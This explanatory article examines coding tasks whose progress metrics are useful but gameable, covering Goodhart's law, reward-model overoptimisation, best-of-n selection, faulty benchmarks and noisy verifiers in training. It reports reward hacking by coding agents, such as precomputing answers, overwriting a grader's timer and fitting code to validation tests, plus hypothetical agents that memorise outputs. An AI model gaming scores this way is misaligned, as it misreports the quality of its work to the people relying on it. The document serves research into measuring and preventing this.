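# Tasks with Good but Gameable Progress Metrics, and Why Small Capability Gains Can Matter Greatly on Them

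## What these tasks are and what is claimed about them

Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, often work to improve a score. The agent changes a program, runs some tests, checks the score and tries again. On many tasks the score is useful but imperfect. It usually rises when the work gets better, but it leaves out part of what makes the work good, and an agent can raise it by cheating. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that fairly small gains in AI capability might greatly improve results on such tasks, including some where checking the work is expensive or takes judgement.

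Suppose a company has a program that reads the day's sales records and prints a total for each customer. The program takes 60 seconds to run, and the company asks an agent to make it faster. The company also supplies a test that runs the program on one sample file, checks the totals and reports the running time. The sample contains only ordinary records, with no refunds, so the test won't detect a new version that prints nonsense whenever a customer gets a refund. It also won't detect code that is too tangled for the company's engineers to change safely.

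The running time is a progress metric, a number that people or agents use to tell whether work on a task is improving. True quality is how good the work is by the standard its user cares about. For this company, that means code that runs fast, gives correct totals on every record that ever comes in, and is easy enough for its staff to maintain. Gaming means improving the metric without improving true quality, and researchers who train models often call it reward hacking.

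A published scoring rule shows how far the two can come apart. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, set agents 32 tasks of this kind, most of them built on scientific programs, and score each finished program as

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

where B is the running time of the original program, T is the running time of the new one, and C is 1 if the new program passes the correctness checks and 0 if it fails. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. Now apply the rule to the sales program, with the company's weak test supplying C. One agent replaces a slow search with a lookup table, gets the time down to 20 seconds and earns 0.67. Another does the same, also deletes the code that handles refunds, reaches 15 seconds and earns 0.75. A third agent copies the right totals for the sample file into the program, prints them after a tenth of a second and earns 0.998. C is 1 every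 time. The company would rank the three programs in exactly the opposite order.

A checker is whatever accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a test suite, a model acting as judge, or a human expert. Its true-positive rate is the share of good work it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of bad work it accepts. Youden's index, or J, is the first rate minus the second. A checker that accepts 95 of 100 good versions of the sales program and 40 of 100 bad ones has a J of 0.55. If it accepted 60 of each, J would be zero, and its verdicts would carry no information about whether a version was good.

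Verification cost is the money, time, computing or expert attention needed to judge one piece of work. The timing test takes a minute of computer time. Finding out whether the code is maintainable takes a good engineer an afternoon, and the agent may produce fifty versions in a day. A common compromise is to use held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. Liu and colleagues give each agent eight hours and a public test that it can run as often as it likes, then time the final program on private inputs that are often larger or freshly randomised. The agent that memorised the sample file would gain nothing on such a test. To test their checks, they wrote 14 programs for two of the tasks, eight of them deliberately invalid. The checks sorted all 14 correctly, which gives a J of 1, but the sample was tiny and the designers had thought of the faults themselves.

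### Omission, noise and gaming

A metric can fall short because it omits some aspects of quality. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (METR, 2025). The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of thin test coverage, bad formatting or generally poor code quality. METR (2026) had project maintainers review changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. This can happen without any cheating, because the tests measured whether the code worked and the maintainers had other requirements as well.

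Noise is a separate problem, in which the score changes even though the work has not. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran 740 speed improvements that three benchmarks use as reference solutions, testing each three times on four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of 102 in GSO, 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf and 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in every rerun. SWE-Perf did poorly because its improvements were tiny, not because the machines were unusually noisy. Its median reference solution changed the running time by 0.03%, while repeated timings of the same solution typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. Noise matters more when the improvement is smaller. Cutting the sales program from 60 seconds to 20 would show up on any machine, but cutting it to 59 might not.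 When Liu and colleagues scored the same programs again, an agent's average moved by about 1.5 points, which is small enough to tell the best agent (67.4%) from the worst (25.5%) but too large to reliably rank agents with similar scores.

Agents sometimes cheat on these tasks. In June 2025 METR reported on a task in which agents had to speed up a script for training language models. In all 21 runs the agent computed the answer beforehand and stored it, so the script only looked fast. On a task about speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, 6 of 24 runs involved tricks such as overwriting the grader's timer. These are old models, but newer ones have done similar things. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found speedups far too large for ordinary optimisation. They traced one of them to an agent that had worked out how the validation procedure tested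 the program and had fitted the code to it. They concluded that raw speedup is unsafe as a benchmark score. They now combine hidden tests with a reading of the agent's record of its work, and leave borderline cases to experts.

Experts are needed because the border is unclear. Suppose the agent notices that the sample file is sorted by customer and writes code that is fast only on sorted files. This is good engineering if the company's files always come sorted, but otherwise the agent has tuned the program to the test. Cui and colleagues suggest asking whether the gain would remain if someone replaced the hidden test data with equivalent data. This helps, but somebody still has to decide what counts as equivalent. True quality depends on what the user wants, which the user may not have written down.

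These failings need different repairs. Timing the program a hundred times removes most of the noise but does nothing about the missing refunds or the memorised totals.

### Verifiability before Greenblatt

The idea that checkable tasks are the ones AI masters is older than Greenblatt's post. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable he meant that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check tracks quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. (He calls the close tracking "low noise", a term that doesn't distinguish among the failings described above.) Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, similarly predicted that AI will automate jobs in which a system can practise, which requires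 that it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. He uses this to explain why AI has progressed much faster in mathematics and code than in creative and strategic work. Both mainly explain what AI systems can learn in training, while Greenblatt adds a claim about what happens once the trained model is in use.

### Greenblatt's classes of task

Greenblatt calls a software task an ES task if its results are easy and cheap to verify, and an ESNI task if it also needs no new ideas, meaning roughly ideas that aren't already on the internet. The sales program comes close. If the company trusts the old version on every kind of record, the agent can check everything except maintainability for pennies by inventing thousands of odd records, running both versions on them, comparing the totals and timing the new version.

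Greenblatt attributes strong results on ES tasks to the AI's ability to write its own test suite and then spend a huge amount of time improving its solution against it. A bad decision shows up as a failed test or a slower run, and the AI goes back and repairs it. This works only if small repairs add up to progress and a decent test suite is fairly easy to write and takes few resources to run. Programs that coordinate many machines suit this approach less well because they are harder to build bit by bit.

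Some of his evidence comes from his own trials, in which he gave agents two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents used a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, splits up the work and keeps the model going. He estimates that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on these projects, with low code quality. He chose not to name the projects, which makes his estimate hard for others to check.

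He then sorts tasks into three levels:

1. ES tasks, where the AI can check its own work as it goes.
2. Tasks that trainers can readily check but the AI cannot. An example would be the sales program if the agent had to hand in one version without ever running it, while the trainers kept the timing test to themselves.
3. Harder-to-check tasks, such as making the program easy to maintain for ten years.

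It seems to him that performance drops much more between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3, though he gives no measurements. At level 2, the AI can no longer check itself during the work, but the company can still train on the task. At level 3, the company can't easily train on it either. So if he is right, most of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from the AI checking its work as it goes, and an AI with even a rough score to work against may do better on a task than the task's training history would suggest.

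### The 20-times estimate

Greenblatt uses time horizons to estimate how much better models do on ESNI tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on ESNI tasks than on METR's suite, which consists mostly of software and research tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he now finds a factor well above 100 plausible. He thought that, as of 1 March 2026, publicly available models had an ESNI horizon of between a month and several years on a budget close to what a human would cost, but a much shorter one at 90% success.

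Multiplying a time horizon by 20 gives a very uncertain result, because the horizon itself is uncertain. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Twenty times the central figure is about 96 hours, a bit over half a working month. Twenty times the interval is 36 to 408 hours, without counting any uncertainty in the 20 itself. METR also calls speculation about horizons of months or years fraught, since its tasks are all self-contained and most months-long human work involves other people. However, a large gap between kinds of task is not unusual, since the same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

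Verifiability alone probably does not explain the whole factor either. Greenblatt attributes most of the gap to differences between the tasks, including how well they suit work in small steps. A project of ten thousand small repairs can take a person years without requiring more than a few days of connected thought at any point.

The ordinary work of AI companies is at the other end. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a companion post, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched the company's engineers on randomly chosen engineering tasks, weighted by value, that take about 5 hours. He saw little progress on tasks that are very hard to verify.

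### The claim

Greenblatt makes this claim in one sentence, in a list of reasons he now expects AI research to speed up sooner. He argues that if AI systems do extremely well on ESNI tasks, it becomes more plausible that "relatively small capability improvements" would lead to much better results on tasks with "pretty good progress metrics". He means metrics that an agent can game or that capture quality imperfectly, but where a better score generally means better work. The tasks he has in mind don't qualify as ES tasks, for instance because verification is expensive or takes a fair amount of judgement.

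Greenblatt offers this as a plausible inference. He reports no experiment that tests it, and he does not say how small the capability gain would be or how large the improvement. His evidence comes from tasks where the score is nearly accurate and takes almost no effort to obtain, and he extends the claim to tasks where the score is less accurate, harder to obtain, or both. Capability gain here has to mean an improvement measured by something other than that score, because otherwise a jump in the score would itself count as a large capability gain and the claim would be empty. If he is right, an agent slightly better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes might go from useless to very useful on the sales program, even on the version of the job that includes refunds and readable code. That could happen if optimizing for running time still mostly leads to better programs, but not if the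 agent used its new skill to fool the test.

This matters for AI research because, in Greenblatt's view, little of that research is clearly ESNI today. He sorts it roughly as follows.

| Work | ESNI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast versions of experiments or model designs from a precise specification | Yes | The AI can compare results at small scale with a slow version that works |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | The requirements are clear |
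| Experiments on prompts and scaffolds | Yes, given a good, cheap benchmark | Results come back cheaply |
| Optimising some applications of AI | Yes | He gives no separate reason |
| Building training environments for AI | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, and unclear how much harm flawed ones do |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear | He gives no separate reason |
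| Optimising many parts of full-scale training runs | No | Checks need expensive experiments, and some changes alter the model's behaviour |
| Most machine-learning research at AI companies | No | Evaluation is expensive, or the ideas, set-up and interpretation take judgement |

He places infrastructure and efficiency work in general close to the class but usually not fully inside it. He is not very confident about how much of the whole is ESNI. If AI systems became very good at ESNI tasks and nothing else, he would expect a moderate speed-up before the companies quickly ran into another bottleneck. Much of the work in the bottom rows does have a score of some kind, such as a model's error rate after a costly training run. The claim is about how soon AI systems could become good at such work.

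## Why choosing by an imperfect score usually improves the work

Greenblatt's claim depends on a flawed score still being worth following. The simplest way to follow a score is best-of-n sampling, in which an agent produces many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. An agent working on the sales program might write 100 versions and keep the fastest one that passes the company's test. Real agents usually also build each version on the one before, but the effect of best-of-n sampling alone is easier to calculate.

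### The gain from picking the best

Suppose that quality and score both vary from candidate to candidate along a bell curve (strictly, that they are jointly normal). Measure each in standard deviations from its own average, and call the results Q and S. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is a normal variable, independent of S, that stands for everything about quality that the score misses. Now pick the candidate with the highest S. The pick depends on the scores alone, so it favours neither high nor low values of Z, and Z still averages zero in the chosen candidate. This leaves

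expected gain in quality = ρ × expected gain in score

with both gains in standard deviations. The best score among 100 candidates is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.6, the chosen candidate is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations better than average in true quality, and with 0.9 it is about 2.3 better. These correlations are illustrations, not measurements of any real task.

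A correlation of 0.6 is mediocre, since the score accounts for only 36% of the variance in quality. Even so, a gain of 1.5 standard deviations puts the chosen version ahead of about 93% of the candidates, and selection picks a worse-than-average version only about 4% of the time. For a checker that can only accept or reject, the comparable measure is Youden's index. If it is above zero, the accepted work is better on average than the whole batch.

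Extra candidates can make up for a poor score, but it takes many of them. The best of 10 candidates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. An agent whose score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality would need about 7,000 candidates to match what a correlation of 0.9 achieves with 100. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the agent writes 100 nearly identical versions of the sales program, a gain of 1.5 standard deviations may be only a few milliseconds.

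### A rare cheat with an unbeatable score

The derivation assumes that score and quality are related in the same way among the top-scoring candidates as among the rest. Gaming breaks this assumption. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 games the score, like the version of the sales program that prints memorised totals, and no legitimate candidate can outscore it. Selection then picks a gamed candidate whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n candidates, or about 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000.

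The table below, also an illustration, combines the two effects. It assumes that the correlation among the honest candidates is 0.6 and that a cheating candidate's true quality is 5 standard deviations below average.

| Candidates | Average gain if nobody cheats | Chance of picking a cheat | Average gain with cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.30 | 4% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 10% | 0.89 |
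| 1,000 | 1.94 | 63% | −2.45 |

Selection works best here at around 40 candidates, and by 1,000 it does far worse than picking at random. A trial run that checked the score against true quality on 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of including no cheats, and the score would then look decent.

Something similar happens on real coding problems when a model keeps trying until an attempt passes the unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) weighs the harm from wrong code that passes against the benefit of a correct solution. When the harm is four times the benefit, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models studied, even if computing is free. When the harm is large enough, the best number is zero.

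A pass that comes after many attempts is more likely to be wrong, even though the tenth attempt at a problem is no worse than the first, because the easy problems drop out early. The problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly ones the model can hardly ever do, so whatever finally passes is likely to be a mistake that the tests missed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing attempts that are wrong as (1 − a)f/p, where a is the chance that an attempt is right, f is the checker's false-positive rate and p is the share of attempts that pass. If a checker passes all correct work and 2% of wrong work, about 2% of what passes is wrong when the model is right half the time, but 66% is wrong when the model is right 1% of the time. When human experts re-marked answers to mathematics problems for that study, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed,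 and language models acting as judges underestimated it.

The false-positive rate can also change with the model that writes the code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that this rate correlates with how often the model solves a problem in a single attempt, using three coding benchmarks. A company that measures its test suite's false-positive rate with one model therefore can't assume the rate will hold for the next.

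### Forms of Goodhart's law

There is an old adage, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this is true. They write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is the error. In most of their results the error is independent of quality. If the error's standard deviation is ε times that of quality, the correlation between score and quality is

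ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²)

They then keep only the top-scoring fraction of candidates and examine how score and quality correlate among those that remain as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero and strong if it turns negative.

The outcome of choosing by an imperfect score depends mostly on how often the score has very large errors. An error of six standard deviations almost never happens if errors follow a bell curve, but it happens occasionally if they follow a power law.

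| True quality | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly, and quality keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Quality rises, then drops back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than quality | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail than quality | The correlation turns negative |

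In the third row, the worrying case, quality has a ceiling but errors can be arbitrarily large, so a candidate with an enormous score almost certainly got it through an enormous error. Its score then carries almost no information about its quality, and picking it is like picking at random. Before scores become that extreme, the correlation turns negative, meaning that among candidates that clear a given bar, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. This happens because a worse candidate needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot.

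El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough warning that, with thick-tailed errors, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than ε can be harmful. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 means keeping at least the top 49%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold in general. If it did, best-of-100 would be a bad idea almost everywhere. In their own example with power laws for both quality and error, ε is 1/256, but the harm starts only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

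They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. The score underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 random settings, score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

Independence between quality and error is a strong assumption, and it is false for a cheat, because the same trick raises the score and ruins the work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, expected quality can fall without bound as selection gets stricter. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its distribution has the thickest tails for the worst candidates.

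Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and sort the outcomes by what happens to quality itself as selection gets stricter:

- **No Goodhart:** the score stays positively correlated with quality among the top candidates, and expected quality goes to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but expected quality still goes to its maximum.
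- **Weak:** expected quality stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** expected quality goes to its minimum.

"Strong" therefore has two meanings in this literature. The case of bounded quality with power-law errors counts as strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but as weak under the 2025 definition, because quality falls back to average but not below it.

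The benign case, which the selection formula describes, sounds contradictory. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it occurs when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error does. This condition guarantees a positive correlation between score and quality across all candidates. The correlation vanishes among the top candidates because their scores are nearly the same while their quality still varies a good deal. If the overall correlation is again 0.6, it falls to 0.23 among the top 1% of candidates by score and 0.17 among the top 0.01%. But the average quality of these groups is 1.6 and 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The score is good at selecting each group, even though it is nearly useless for choosing within it.

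Their example of the strong form combines exponentially distributed quality with power-law errors, with large errors occurring when quality is low. Pushing the score up then drives expected quality to zero, its minimum. They chose this arrangement to produce that result, so the example shows that it can happen but is not evidence of how common it is.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that optimisation of general-purpose AI systems should therefore have a principled limit. The second claim is right as far as the theorems go, since finding the breaking point requires knowing the tail of the error, which is hard to observe. The first claim is weaker, because the theorems give good and bad outcomes under different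 conditions, and not knowing which conditions apply doesn't make the bad outcomes the default. A company that optimises against an easily measured score can also pause occasionally to check true quality by a more laborious method, which may reveal that quality has started to fall before much damage is done.

Software scores don't fit these models neatly. A score such as the one in *Accelerate Bench* can't exceed 1, so its errors have no thick tail. But the memorised sales program scored 0.998, and a cluster of cheating solutions at the top of the range does as much damage as a thick tail.

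### The measured rise and fall of true reward

For years people had seen optimisation go too far, but they had not measured it carefully because judging true quality takes so many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by simulating the humans. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-family models against the proxies, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher reward.

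The gold score went up and later came down, while the proxy score kept climbing. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the spread of answers has moved from that of the original model. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the gain R in gold score as

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how steeply true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, its square root, is about 1.9 for 100 candidates and only about 3.2 for 60,000. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

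Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derive essentially the selection formula above and note that, under that formula alone, true reward would always rise with the proxy. They attribute the fall mostly to heavy optimisation producing answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward held up better under optimisation.

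In their experiments, a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The more capable model therefore didn't exploit the proxy any more than the weaker one in that experiment. However, they tested only two sizes and thought both models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could do so, as an agent does when it overwrites a grader's timer.

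Later work has found the same rise and then decline in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs.

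Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. They show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Optimising harder stops helping once K passes roughly log M, because the data can't support finer distinctions. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains well, although for the smallest proxy log M itself did almost as well (R² of 0.992 against 0.990). If the law held exactly, doubling the peak gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, so a team that started with 600 would need about 130 billion.

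Aouad and colleagues compare choosing by an imperfect score to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve when the feedback is noisy. These laws describe scores that a model has learned from examples, and a test suite that runs the code will have different errors.

### A chain of accepted updates

Coding agents usually build each version on the last one that improved the score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that true quality can fall at every step of such a chain even though the score rises each time.

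An example with ten tasks shows how the proof works. True quality is the number of tasks a program gets right, however long it takes. The score counts only the tasks it gets right before a timeout. The first program solves all ten tasks too slowly, so its true quality is 10 and its score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one of the slow tasks in time but fail another. This raises the score by one, so the update is accepted, but it lowers true quality by one. After five updates, both are 5. In general, with 2k tasks, the score rises from 0 to k while true quality falls from 2k to k.

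Nobody in this example is trying to cheat. The score omits the slow successes every time, so the losses accumulate across updates, whereas random noise would partly average out. This makes a chain of selections riskier than a single one. Losses would accumulate in the same way if an agent gained a little speed in each round by dropping one more unusual kind of sales record.

The proposition shows that such chains exist, but not that agents are likely to produce them. If most changes that speed up a program leave the rest of it alone, the chain will mostly improve the work. Moser and colleagues also suggest keeping the short timeout for everyday decisions and occasionally rerunning everything with a longer one to reveal the lost successes. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow when the agent adapts to the schedule of these reruns.

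### A faulty benchmark that worked

SWE-bench Verified was useful even though many of its tests were bad. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change resolves the issue without breaking anything else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removing those with faulty tests or unclear instructions.

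The review missed many faulty tests. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems alone make up about 16% of the full set of 500. Some tests also accept incorrect solutions, as the maintainers' reviews for METR showed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier judged the error rate relatively low, but its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

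OpenAI nevertheless says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release. A benchmark with faulty tests can still do this. Suppose, as a worst case, that 16.4% of the problems have tests that no correct solution can pass, and that models are as good at these problems as at the rest.

| Problems the model can really solve | Score | Share of its failures caused by bad tests |
|---|---|---|
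| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 79% | 76% |
| 99% | 83% | 94% |

The first two models are easy to rank because their scores are 33 points apart, even though the bad tests take points from both. Near the maximum score, models differ little in real ability, and most of the remaining points depend on faulty tests. A model that gains a few points there may have got better at writing code, or may only have matched what a faulty test checks for. In the correlation formula, the errors stay the same size while the differences in ability shrink. The correlation is 0.995 if errors that vary between models are a tenth as large as the differences in ability, but falls to 0.71 if the two are equally large.

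In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. On 1 September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. A model that scores 97% fails 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 with bad tests. The worst case in the table is therefore too pessimistic. A test that requires a particular function name rejects most correct solutions, but a model can still pass it by guessing the project's conventions, by luck, or by having seen the real fix in training. OpenAI considers such exposure in training a serious problem and describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. So the top scores don't show that the tests were fine, and a difference of 0.6 points between two models at 96% or 97% is very weak evidence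 about which one writes better code.

OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark for faulty tasks too. Tests that wrongly reject correct work can't account for a 57-point rise, but they could easily determine which of two models near 80% scores higher.

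## Training a model on a score that is sometimes wrong

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model as it was. Training changes the model, so a checker's mistakes can affect everything the model does afterwards. For code and mathematics, AI companies often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or another model checks each attempt. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

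1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker scores each attempt, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.

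Suppose three of eight attempts to speed up the sales program pass the company's test. The average score is 0.375, so each pass gets +1.29 and each fail gets −0.77. If one of the three passing programs prints nonsense for refunds, it still gets +1.29. If that program is the only one of the eight to pass, it gets +2.65, because the method gives the largest boost to rare successes. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

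### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether a checker's errors only slow this process or can also change its outcome. Their answer depends on Youden's index, J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With pass/fail scoring, J is also the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones.

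Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Under GRPO, in the simplest case,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts, which itself depends on p. J/σ is the gap between right and wrong answers after step 3 of the algorithm. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. Training works by comparing right attempts with wrong ones, and such comparisons are rare when nearly all attempts are of one kind. A probability close to 0 or 1 is also hard to shift.

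Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction:

- **J above zero:** the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero.
- **J at zero:** the share drifts without a trend.
- **J below zero:** the share of wrong answers grows until the model gets everything wrong.

As long as J is positive, training with a noisy checker should reach the same result as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. By the equation, when half its attempts are wrong, a model would learn about 59% as fast with the checker from the earlier example, which has a J of 0.55, as with a perfect one.

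To test the equation, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the correct verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
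| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse in the last row may be somewhat exaggerated, because a failing model may write longer answers, and the training software scored any answer over the length limit as zero. The claim that all positive values of J lead to the same final result remains untested. The noisier runs finished lower, but 1,410 steps were too few to show whether they would have caught up.

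The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. On a problem where 87% of attempts are wrong, the model learns about 2.3 times as fast, according to the equation, from the checker that rejects good work as from the one that accepts bad work. The first checker passes few attempts, but all of them are correct and each earns a large boost. The second passes so many wrong attempts that a pass is weak evidence of good work. The two speeds are equal when half the attempts are wrong, and the order reverses when fewer are wrong. False positives therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where a model has the most to learn.

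The equation rests on several assumptions:

- The checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, whatever is wrong with it.
- Each verdict's error is independent of the others.
- The training steps are small, and the group is large enough for averages to be reliable.
- The model sometimes gets the problem right. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.
- J stays on the same side of zero throughout. The theory lets the error rates change over time, but the experiments kept them fixed.

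The first assumption matters most because it rules out a model learning which wrong answers are marked correct. Flipping verdicts at random guarantees that this assumption holds.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on larger models, mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. They trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three unit tests, and evaluated on 90 others using correct verdicts. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for all 16 attempts at it. These are Qwen3 8B's best scores, averaged over three to six runs. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, less a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

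| Verdicts reversed | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. The best score can overstate how well a run did if it happened to peak early, so Plesner and colleagues also averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. On that average, noise lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point at every level tested up to 20%, and by 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim that 20% noise is safe in general.

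The model can tolerate these errors because its updates still point the right way on average. Reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses the update from that group. If this happens 30% of the time, 70% of updates go the right way and 30% go the wrong way, so the average update is 40% of its usual size. The model learns more slowly, but on a small set of easy problems it has time to catch up. Errors that affect attempts individually seem to be worse, because they scramble the ranking within a group. When each test result had its own 10% chance of being wrong, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.854, though that figure comes from only two runs.

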